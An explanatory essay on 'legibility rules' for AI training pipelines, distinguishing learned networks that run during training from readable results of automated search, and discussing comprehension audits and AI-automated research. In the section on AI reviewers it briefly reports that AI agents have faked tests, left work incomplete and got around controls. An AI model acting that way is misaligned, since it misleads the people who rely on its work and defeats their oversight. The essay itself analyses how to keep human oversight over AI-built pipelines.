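# Legibility rules for AI training: neural networks that run inside training versus readable results of automated search

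## Training pipelines and why people would require them to be legible

A legibility rule requires that humans be able to understand how a developer trains an AI system, or named parts of that process, before the training goes ahead. The training pipeline is everything that turns data and computing power into a trained model. It includes the selection of data, the model's architecture, the loss or reward that scores its output, the rule that updates the model in response, and the settings of all these.

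A legibility rule for training pipelines requires less than a full understanding of AI. Nobody can yet read a finished language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. But the pipeline that sets those parameters has mostly been ordinary software, which an engineer with time and access could read line by line. Automation threatens this because AI systems now write much of the software, faster than people read it. Some parts of a pipeline are also produced by machine learning or automated search, so even a patient reader may find no human reasoning behind them.

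### One training run

A language model is a program that predicts text and can, after further training, answer questions and write code. To train one, a company first prepares the data. Raw text from the web is full of spam and duplicates, so the company discards much of it, decides what share of the rest should be code, encyclopaedia articles or forum posts, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company can automate the discarding with a quality classifier, a learned model that scores each document so that the company can drop those with low scores. The classifier is usually a neural network, so its standard of quality is encoded in its parameters, and people can't read it there.

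Next the company fixes the architecture, the plan of the neural network that will become the model. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, and the architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide each one is and how they connect. The parameters start out random. Engineers also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings the model does not learn, such as the amount of text it processes at each step. A search program can run many small trials to choose both the architecture and the hyperparameters, then return the options that performed best. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, argues that AI can search a larger space of learning algorithms than researchers can explore by hand. People can read the result of a search, such as a layer plan or a single number, but it may come without an explanation of why it works.

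Then the model starts to predict. It reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it did: for each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Averaged over $N$ tokens, with $\theta$ standing for the parameters, the loss is

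$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. A short program can check the answer to a sum. No formula exists for qualities such as helpfulness, so developers commonly train a second neural network, called a reward model, on human judgments and use it to score the answers.

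Last comes the update rule, which turns the loss into changes in the parameters. It works from the gradient, a list with one number per parameter, each number giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The simplest rule moves every parameter a small way against its gradient:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a hyperparameter. If a parameter has a gradient of 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02. The rules in everyday use also keep running averages of past gradients, but they still fit in a few lines. A learned optimizer replaces those lines with a network that takes in gradients and puts out changes, and behind it there is no formula to inspect except the network's own parameters.

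The company repeats the prediction and the update many thousands of times, so a mistake in the pipeline affects the whole model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that such flaws are expensive to repair, because the model must be retrained, and that people may never detect them in the finished model. This is the main practical reason to ask that people understand the pipeline before training begins.

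### AI systems as builders of AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude, the company's family of AI models, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. This benefit also weakens the case for having a person read the code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes.

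Agents do more than write code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour, whereas before June agents had done less work than people. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale a system up, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents produce. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Those interventions do not necessarily show that researchers understood the work. As Bodkin and colleagues observe, the count does not distinguish a researcher who follows the code from one who sees a bad result and asks for another try.

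Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. A person can do all of that without knowing how the result works. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, says he barely looks at raw code any more.

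It is less certain how much this speeds up AI progress. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The factor of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Its companion, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's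 Risk Report* (2026), judges that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, so there are still people closely involved in the work who could be asked to explain it. For a legibility rule, this matters more than the exact size of the speed-up.

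There is some data on whether those people are reading less. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that do AI work. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 54% on changes without detectable AI use. On changes with detectable AI use, they ended 64% below the early-2024 level for changes without it. But the paper's monthly counts imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, so comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.4 to 1.1. The share of changes without detected AI use that a second person reviewed stayed near 80%. Reviewers seem to be giving each change somewhat less attention, even though the changes are considerably longer. Public repositories may also be a poor guide to practice inside the leading companies.

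Bodkin and colleagues do not yet accept that AI reviewers will fill the gap, though Anthropic's retrospective test gives the idea some support. AI agents have faked tests, left work incomplete and got around controls, and nobody has shown that AI review catches such behaviour well enough to do without human understanding. Their argument puts the burden of proof on those who would automate the check, which seems right for training pipelines in particular, since a flaw there can pass unnoticed into every copy of a model.

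For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample leans towards people who already think about the subject, because the 182 invitations were aimed at authors and workshop participants in the area. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response by developers or governments when someone crosses them. One warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. A legibility rule that names particular components is very concrete, so its supporters need to address that worry.

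### Comprehension audits

The most complete current proposal for enforcing human understanding is the comprehension audit, from Bodkin and colleagues. An auditor, preferably from outside the company but working inside it for months, picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety scheme for leading AI models that requires developers to demonstrate such understanding as a condition of continuing.

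Auditors examine a "contribution", a unit of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. Examples include changing the training recipe and adding a dataset. One contribution may contain hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much an AI did. The audit meeting is held at short notice to prevent cramming. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Auditors check whether the contributors understood the work when they approved it. Different people may have understood different parts, as long as someone understood each important aspect.

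The depth that the auditors expect depends on the subject, in three tiers:

| Tier | What contributors must show | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Thorough knowledge | Architecture and design, behaviour of the software, process of the research |
| Familiarity | Good acquaintance and due diligence | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | No more than the industry at large understands about deep learning | Model internals, root causes of model behaviour |

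"Architecture" in the first row includes the neural network's design, the software components, the choice of datasets and the approach to optimization. The last row addresses the objection that nobody can explain why a deep network behaves as it does, so everyone would fail an audit that required such an explanation.

Auditors give one of three grades. A pass requires adequate answers on every aspect they examine. A conditional pass covers a gap in a noncritical area, or one left by a departing expert, and sets a deadline for closing it. A single critical gap or a pattern of weak answers in an important component results in a failure. The contributors must stop developing the work, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases, until the auditors verify a remedy. The halt remains in place during an appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly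 loses its authority to release anything and must roll back earlier releases.

Auditors cannot question everyone about everything, so they sample. If a fraction $f$ of contributions would fail an audit and the auditors pick $n$ at random, they catch at least one failure with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. A 99% chance of catching one takes 17 audits if 25% of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Random sampling suits the danger the scheme is meant to address, a general decay of understanding across a laboratory. It is much less suited to finding a single opaque component in an otherwise well-understood pipeline, though the scheme also lets auditors look for one deliberately. A legibility rule for named parts would apply every time a developer used one of them.

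No laboratory has yet tried the scheme. According to the proposal, a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits would take an estimated 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, excluding onboarding and arranging access. Paying for those hours would cost very little compared with training a leading model. If legibility is a large burden, it must be because developers have to give up some components.

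Bodkin and colleagues offer almost no guidance on those components. They make no provision for learned optimizers, quality classifiers or reward models. A learned optimizer fits their tiers awkwardly because it is both an approach to optimization and a network with its own internals. Automated search appears once, in a fictional example that Claude drafted and the authors edited. In it, a team has built software that tries many configurations for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and automatically promotes the version with the best combined score. The team explains the design well, but then an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team lead believes the software excludes it, but the software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An incomplete run could therefore be promoted partly on scores for tests that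 were never run. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

The team fails because it doesn't understand its own search procedure. In the published exchange, the auditor never asks why a winning configuration beat the others, and accepts that the team set the weights in the combined score by tuning them against six earlier searches. In a second fictional case, an engineer who can't say which of three causes produced an odd benchmark result still passes, having noticed the anomaly, listed the possible causes and recorded it as unresolved. Under this standard, a team may use a number without knowing why it works, as long as the team can explain how it got the number. A stricter regulator might also want to know why the number works.

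The proposal leaves open which machine-made parts a legibility rule should exclude. The rule could forbid running networks, the learned networks that operate while another model trains or while developers choose its data. It could also forbid searched artifacts, the readable results of an automated search, when nobody can give reasons for them. Either choice would make training less efficient. The compute multiplier measures this loss as the factor by which training compute must rise to reach the same performance without the forbidden parts. How large it would be is also an open question.

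## What separates a running network from a searched artifact

A learned network counts as a running network if a developer runs it during another model's training or data selection and its outputs affect the result. Learned optimizers, neural quality classifiers and reward models are examples. A searched artifact may be a formula, a program, an architecture or a list of numbers. The same kind of automated trial and error can produce either one, but they differ in what remains in the training pipeline afterward.

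Two update rules show the difference. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, meta-trained a small neural network to act as an optimizer, adjusting it according to how well the models it helped to train performed. Anyone who uses Celo2 has to run this network at every step of training. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over short programs instead. Their software repeatedly mutated the code of a standard optimizer and kept the versions that trained small models best. They derived Lion, an update rule of a few lines, from the winner. A developer can use Lion by copying those lines and needs nothing else from the search.

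### Three tests

A component passes the evaluation test if the pipeline evaluates no learned function during training or data selection. A function is learned if an automatic procedure has fitted its parameters. Celo2 fails this test. Lion passes, even though a search chose the two constants in its formula, because the written steps account for nearly everything it does. The more fitted constants a formula has, the closer it comes to a learned function, so this test can't settle every case by itself.

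The evaluation test also needs a limit, because almost every search evaluates learned functions somewhere. A search for good data proportions, for example, may train many trial models and measure each one. But if the search returns "40% code", a reader can apply that figure to any collection of documents without the trial models. The test therefore covers networks whose outputs enter the pipeline one by one, as scores for documents or changes to parameters, but not networks that only helped to find a readable setting.

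To pass the prediction test, a component must have a description from which a reader can work out its output for a new input. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, passes easily. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, gives its update of a parameter $\theta$ as

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, and $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square. The small number $\lambda$ pulls parameters towards zero, and the tiny $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable. Suppose a parameter is 0.5, with $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\hat m_t = 0.02$ and $\hat v_t = 0.0004$. The fraction is then almost exactly 1, and anyone with a calculator can check that the parameter moves to 0.49895.

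The test follows a standard that Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton was writing mainly about predictive models, but the standard also applies to parts of a pipeline. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. A large model can also take little effort to step through. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a chain of questions, may have too many branches to read, even though any single case passes through only a few of them.

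In the deletion test, the developer hypothetically deletes everything that produced the component: the search code, the meta-training tasks and the labelled examples. The component passes if everything that training still needs is readable. *PyLO* (Janson, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), a software library for learned optimizers, comes close to this deletion. It leaves out all the meta-training code, which makes it smaller and easier to understand, but it still has to load the optimizer's weights (the network's parameters) and evaluate a small network for every parameter of the model. VeLO, one of the optimizers it offers, took 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and after the deletion the result of that computation would remain only as numbers that nobody can interpret.

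"Readable" here has to mean what Lipton calls decomposable, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. AdamW qualifies because people can say what every symbol in it does. Anyone can print out the weights of a learned optimizer like VeLO, but nobody can explain them individually.

Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, which means understanding the learning procedure itself, for example through a proof that training will converge to a unique solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but not for deep learning, so a legibility rule that required algorithmic transparency would forbid AdamW and every other deep learning optimizer.

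None of the three tests concerns secrecy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for proprietary ones. A ten-line update rule could pass all three tests when an auditor examines it, even if the company that owns it keeps it private.

### Readable without reasons

A reader can work out everything a component does without knowing why it does it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, make a similar distinction for automated decisions about people. They call a system inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection", and nonintuitive when people can inspect the rules but can't sensibly explain why the rules hold.

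Selbst and Barocas describe an old credit-scoring system that gave applicants 39 points for having lived at their address for less than six months. Applicants got 30 points between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for the next two years. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the system to show how complicated scoring can become, but the rules for time at an address are easy to apply. They come without an explanation of why someone who moved last month should look as creditworthy as someone who has stayed for seven and a half years.

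Describing the rules remedies inscrutability, but remedying nonintuitiveness requires explaining why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas treat simulatability as the minimum form of understanding, because a person can work out what a model would do without learning why.

The same distinction applies to the parts of a training pipeline. The prediction and deletion tests determine whether a component's function is readable. Separately, people understand its origin if they can give reasons for its form beyond its success in a search. A record of the search is not enough. Chen and colleagues document theirs in detail, including the number of competing programs, but that record doesn't explain the constants the search left behind.

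AdamW is readable, and people understand why each part is there. The running average of gradients reduces oscillation. Dividing by the typical size of the gradient gives each parameter its own step size. The pull towards zero is kept out of the division, which would otherwise rescale it. However, no argument fixes the length of a running average to the third decimal place.

The program that won Chen and colleagues' search was also readable before they simplified it. It passed the gradient through an arcsine, multiplied the model's weights by 0.4602 and computed a hyperbolic cosine that it never used. A reader could follow every line, but the search produced no explanation for the value 0.4602.

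People understand the origin of some components they cannot read. Yang used a language model to expand small collections of specialised documents into larger and more varied ones, because models learn new facts inefficiently from a few documents. That purpose is clear, but nobody can work out from the language model's parameters which sentences it will write about a new document.

Disco103 is an update rule for reinforcement learning that an automated search discovered. It outperformed PPO, a widely used hand-designed algorithm, on benchmarks, but it is neither readable nor understood. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls its internals an uninspected black box. Disco103 runs as a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one update to the next, so the same experience can lead to different updates at different times. When Luo erased that memory after every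 update, the range of reward sizes over which the rule could learn a simple catching game shrank from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand. A reader would therefore need the contents of the memory, as well as the network's parameters, to predict what Disco103 will do.

| | Origin understood | Origin not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Function readable | AdamW | Chen and colleagues' winning program, before simplification |
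| Function not readable | Yang's language model that writes training text | Disco103 |

Celo2 belongs in the same category as Disco103. Its designers can explain the statistics they feed into the network and how they scale its output, but they can say only that the weights did well in meta-training.

### Hard cases

Some components pass one test and fail another, so the definitions need an order of priority. A neural network that fails the evaluation test is a running network, whatever its size. Any other learned function that fails the evaluation test counts as a running network only if it also fails the prediction test or the deletion test.

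| Component | Evaluation test | Prediction test | Deletion test | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear word-count classifier with millions of weights | Fails | Passes | Passes | Searched artifact |
| Optimizer network with about 1,000 parameters | Fails | Passes, by long arithmetic | Fails | Running network |
| Formula full of unexplained constants | Passes | Passes | Passes | Searched artifact |
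| Generated program of 10,000 lines | Passes, if it contains no learned function | Fails until people have mastered it | Passes line by line | Neither, until people have mastered it |
| Network run once to select documents, leaving a very long list | Fails | Fails | Passes in form only | Running network |
| Teacher network that writes training text | Fails | Fails | Passes in form only | Running network |

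The linear classifier has one weight for each word and scores a document by adding up the weights of the words in it. Nobody will read millions of weights, but scoring a 500-word document takes at most 500 look-ups and additions. Each weight also has a plain meaning, because one more occurrence of a word changes the score by the same amount whatever else the document contains. The classifier is linear, which Selbst and Barocas say makes a model easier to understand, but it also has a large number of variables, which they say makes a model harder to understand.

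Readers can still misinterpret the weights. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age. Similarly, a word's weight depends on which other words are in the table. This dependence matters to a reader who wants a reason for the weight, but not to one who only wants to compute the score. If the developer replaced the table with thousands of deep decision trees, a reader could no longer work out a score in reasonable time, and the classifier would count as a running network even though it contains no neural network.

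Some optimizer networks are small enough that a person could conceivably calculate their outputs by hand. The design that Moudgil and colleagues started from has 39 inputs, two layers of four units each and 197 parameters, though they found that layers of eight units worked better. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a larger network, with 37,389 parameters. With about 1,000 parameters, one output takes roughly 1,000 multiplications, so at ten seconds each a person would need nearly three hours. That time is arguably reasonable by Lipton's standard, and Lipton suggests that a compact network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

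After three hours, however, this person knows only one output and still can't say what any of the weights is for, so the network fails the deletion test. Because the definition sets no minimum size, a rule against running networks will exclude some that a patient person could check by hand. This is a drawback of the definition, but a size limit would have to fall somewhere between 197 and 37,389 parameters, and the choice would be equally arbitrary.

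Careful reading often helps with a formula full of unexplained constants. Chen and colleagues' winning program squares a number, takes the square root, and divides the original number by the result, which leaves only the number's sign, +1 or −1. Two of the odd constants, 0.899 and 1.109, work together as one slow running average that keeps about 0.997 of its old value at each step. None of this was apparent from the search, and people found it by ordinary algebra. The algebra shows what the constants do, but it can't by itself explain why the running average should be so slow.

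Muon, an optimizer that people designed, contains constants that look just as arbitrary. PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, lists them in its documentation as 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315. Muon treats each update as a matrix and tries to give all of the matrix's directions similar strength. It does this by repeatedly replacing each strength $s$ with

$$3.4445\,s - 4.775\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5.$$

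One pass raises a weak direction from a strength of 0.1 to 0.34. According to the blog post *What's Muon?*, Keller Jordan found the original constants by gradient descent with a bias for steep curves, which lift weak directions quickly. The constants came from a search but have a stated purpose, so they belong in the same column of the grid as AdamW. Celo2 applies the same three constants to the output of its network, so a single update rule can contain both a searched artifact and a running network.

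Generated programs are becoming common, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Someone has to inspect a program before it can pass the evaluation test, because it can store a network's weights as a table of numbers. If it contains only ordinary code, each line is readable, but the program as a whole may still be hard to predict. Even simple tasks can produce long rule lists. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports that a system merging readable rules from several trained agents needed 921 to 1,218 rules to balance a pole on a cart and 1,694 to 2,434 for another standard control task. A person can trace one decision through those rules without being able to say how they all behave together.

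Teams of engineers can understand ten thousand lines of code if they divide the work, which Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits allow. Until some group of people understands all of it between them, the program is code that nobody understands, rather than a running network or a searched artifact. A legibility rule should treat it that way whether a machine or a departed employee wrote it.

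The evaluation test has to cover data selection because a network can select documents once and then be deleted. Training needs only the list of chosen documents, and every entry on the list is readable. If the deletion test were the only one, a developer could pass it by running a quality classifier before training, saving its decisions and deleting it. But a reader cannot tell from the list whether a new document would have been chosen. *Auditability Is Not One Property* makes a similar distinction for agents: replaying a recorded run recovers the record without explaining what caused it, and a visible record of where a decision came from does not show how the network reached it.

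A teacher network's output is ordinary prose, so on the surface it is the most readable of the six cases. An auditor can judge whether any page is accurate. But nobody can work out what the teacher would write next, or why it covered one topic at length and skipped another. Writing the data is a way of choosing it, so the teacher meets the definition of a running network.

Two exemptions limit this rule. The first is for the model being trained, because reinforcement learning requires it to learn from its own answers. An earlier copy that writes text for a later run still counts as a running network. Yang tried a version of self-teaching in which a model generates extra training text from a fixed stock of human data, without learning from an existing instruction-following model. If a separate network writes that text, it counts too, even though there is no outside teacher. The second exemption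 is for text that a developer collects from the web, even if a chatbot wrote some of it, because the developer did not run the chatbot to produce the data. This leaves some machine-written text in the pipeline, but without the exemption a developer would have to establish who or what wrote every page.

### The narrow rule and the broad rule

Under the narrow rule, a developer may not train a model with a running network in the pipeline. The ban covers any learned neural network, of any size, that the developer or a contractor runs while the model trains, or runs to select, score or write individual pieces of the model's training data, if the network's outputs affect the result. The model under training is exempt. The ban also covers any other learned function that fails the evaluation test and either the prediction test or the deletion test. It still applies if the developer saves a network's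 outputs and then deletes the network. The developer may use any searched artifact if people can explain, before training begins, what it does, even if no one can explain why it works. Code of any length must meet the same condition.

The broad rule includes all of this and also bars the developer from using a searched artifact unless someone can give reasons for it before training begins. The reasons must explain what the artifact does and why that should help training. A high score in the search doesn't count as a reason, and neither does a careful record of the search, although Selbst and Barocas argue that such documentation can sometimes justify a model where intuition fails. People may work out the reasons after the search, and nobody has to defend the last decimal place of a constant or prove that training will converge.

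## Learned optimizers and other update rules that run as networks

The narrow and broad rules both forbid learned optimizers. How much a developer would lose by complying depends on how much better these networks train models than the best hand-written update rules do.

### One update, step by step

A learned optimizer usually works on each parameter of the model separately. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard design that computes 39 numbers, called features, for each parameter at every training step. These include the parameter's value, its gradient, and three running averages of the gradient, known as momentum, which keep 90%, 99% and 99.9% of their old value at each step. Other features measure the typical size of recent gradients, both for the parameter and for its row and column in the weight matrix. Eleven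 more encode how many steps have passed.

Suppose that at step 1,000 a parameter is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.02. If the fastest momentum was 0.01, it becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.011. If the running average of the squared gradient was 0.0001, it becomes 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02² = 0.000115. Dividing the momentum by the square root of that average gives another feature, about 1.03.

The features pass through two layers of 32 units, and a final layer returns two numbers, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. The parameter then moves:

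$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - 0.001 \times d \times e^{0.001\,m}.$$

If the network returns $d = 1.5$ and $m = 200$, the step is 0.001 × 1.5 × 1.221 = 0.00183, and the parameter falls from 0.5 to 0.49817. A negative $d$ would raise the parameter instead. The exponential is always positive, so $m$ can change the size of the step but not its direction. Only a large $m$ has much effect, since doubling the step requires an $m$ of about 693.

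The network in this design has about 2,400 weights. It runs once for each parameter of the model at every step, using the same weights each time, so a model with 124 million parameters needs 124 million evaluations per step.

Moudgil and colleagues simplified the design for Celo2. In tests of a basic version on a 30-million-parameter language model, dropping the magnitude lowered the final loss from 3.900 to 3.812. They also rescaled the network's output to a fixed typical size at every step; without this rescaling, the loss was 3.961. The user sets the learning rate by hand, as with an ordinary optimizer, so the user controls how far the parameters move overall and the network controls each parameter's share of that movement.

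### Meta-training on short practice runs

The weights of the optimizer network come from meta-training. The developer uses the network to train a small practice model for $N$ steps, records the practice model's loss at each step, and adjusts the network to make the total smaller:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_\tau(\theta_n)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the optimizer's weights, $\theta_n$ for the practice model's parameters after $n$ steps, $\tau$ for the practice task, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ for an average over tasks.

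A gradient for $\phi$ calculated backward through a long chain of updates is very noisy, because small effects can explode or vanish along the way. Huang and colleagues instead change the optimizer's weights slightly at random, try the opposite change, and shift the weights towards whichever version gave lower losses. They compare the two versions over stretches of 50 practice steps, without waiting for the whole run to finish.

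The practice tasks are tiny. Both Celo2 and the optimizers of Huang and colleagues were trained on four collections of images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. Moudgil and colleagues also rescaled the practice model's parameters at random to expose the optimizer to a wider range of gradients. This mattered more than any other choice they tested. Without it, the loss on the small language model rose from 3.812 to 4.417.

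Celo2's practice runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, and about half ended before step 450 because the sampling favoured short runs. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 19,074 steps, so most of that training was beyond the length of any practice run.

Errors also accumulate, because each update starts from the parameters the previous one left. For example, an error that grew by 0.1% a step would be about seven times as large after 2,000 steps and about 190 million times as large after 19,074. A flaw that does little harm in a short practice run could therefore ruin a real training run.

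Meta-training on longer runs doesn't solve the problem. An untrained optimizer often makes a long run diverge, which produces large, noisy gradients that can destabilise meta-training or make it collapse. Starting every run from the beginning also uses most of the computation on early steps that the optimizer soon handles well.

Huang and colleagues address both difficulties with a method called ELO (efficient long-horizon learning). After each practice run, they save the practice model at the point where its loss was lowest. The next run starts from that saved state with 80% probability, so a chain of short runs can reach far into training. When they raised this probability from 10% to 90%, the furthest step reached in meta-training rose from 5,153 to 91,221.

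To keep the late stages stable, ELO first trains the network to imitate a hand-written optimizer. The hand-written optimizer makes all the updates at first, and the network gradually takes over until it makes them alone. As it does, the objective shifts from imitation to lowering the loss. For the version of Celo2 trained this way, Muon worked best as the hand-written optimizer.

### AdamW and Muon as the rules to beat

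AdamW treats each parameter separately, while Muon, introduced in 2024, evens out the strengths of the directions in the update to a whole weight matrix. If two directions start with strengths of 1 and 0.1, two passes of Muon's polynomial bring them to about 1.11 and 0.99. Directions that appear only weakly in the gradient then affect the update nearly as much as dominant ones. Muon leaves embeddings (the tables that represent tokens as numbers) and parameters stored as single lists to Adam, the rule AdamW builds on.

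Muon's advantage over AdamW varies. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) tests three ways of applying Muon to a state-space model, an alternative to the usual language-model architecture. The best reached AdamW's final loss after about 580 million tokens, while AdamW needed a billion. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Muon lowered the loss of a more conventional 561-million-parameter model slightly faster than Adam did, but ended at a similar level.

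Because Muon is readable, the narrow rule would let a developer keep any gains from it. Where Muon outperforms AdamW, a developer who gives up learned optimizers therefore loses only their advantage over Muon. Comparing them with AdamW instead can overstate their value.

### From VeLO to ELO

VeLO, from 2022, was an attempt to make a general-purpose optimizer by meta-training on thousands of varied tasks. The meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. VeLO outperformed Adam on many kinds of tasks and set its own learning rate. But according to Moudgil and colleagues, it failed to generalize to models with more than 600 million parameters. That made it of little use for large language models, where saving computation would matter most.

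Celo2, published in February 2026, needed 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. It remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of its practice tasks. Moudgil and colleagues say in one place that it outperformed AdamW and VeLO at that scale, and in another that it was competitive with them. They trained the language model on 10 tokens per parameter, half the ratio they used for smaller models, because they lacked the computing power for more. On an image-recognition task, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included the same images.

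The comparison with Muon is more informative, because it isolates what the network contributes. Celo2 applies Muon's matrix step to the output of its network, while Muon applies the same step to a running average of the gradient. With the scaling of the updates set to match as well, the two methods differ only in this respect. Moudgil and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with each:

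| Optimizer | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2 with Muon's scaling | 3.35588 |
| Muon | 3.35636 |
| Celo2 with its default scaling | 3.36785 |

Celo2's final validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training, was 0.00048 lower than Muon's, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) reports that, for a model of the same size and nearly the same amount of text, Muon's final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0005 over three runs with different random starting points. The same paper introduces a hand-written variant of Muon that lowered the loss by 0.0035, about seven times Celo2's margin. Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, however, so it might help a developer who planned to stop early.

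ELO, from July 2026, produced the strongest learned optimizer of this line. Huang and colleagues applied it to Celo2 and called the result ELO-Celo2. Meta-training took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one GPU, against 5 hours and 11 minutes for their own run of Celo2's method. They plot the losses as curves, and different versions of the paper cover different model sizes:

| Model size | Training text | Outcome |
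|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 0.6 billion tokens | ELO-Celo2 lowest |
| 124 million | 2.5 billion tokens | ELO-Celo2 lowest, with a small advantage over Muon |
| 350 million | 7 billion tokens | ELO-Celo2 on a par with Muon |
| 1.3 billion | about 10 billion tokens | Muon lowest |

ELO-Celo2 beat AdamW on the language models and on two image-recognition models. It did worse against Muon as the models grew. Four sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a developer of large models would want it to do better as models grow.

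The win at 124 million parameters also deserves some caution. Huang and colleagues chose the 80% probability of resuming a saved run because it gave the lowest loss on GPT-2 at that same size, although a much lower probability had done better on a small image task. They also tuned Muon's learning rate and weight decay, but the learned optimizer had an additional setting fitted to the test.

ELO-Celo2 also depends heavily on hand-written rules. It imitates Muon during meta-training and applies Muon's matrix step to every update of a weight matrix. In Celo2's language-model tests, another hand-written rule, Adam, updated the embeddings. A ban on running networks inside training would leave a developer with Muon, more or less.

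It would also free some memory. Celo2 stores about five numbers for each parameter, including the parameter itself, while Adam stores three. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, that is 26 gigabytes for Celo2 and 15.6 for Adam. Celo2 also takes about 1.3 times as long as Adam because of the matrix step it shares with Muon.

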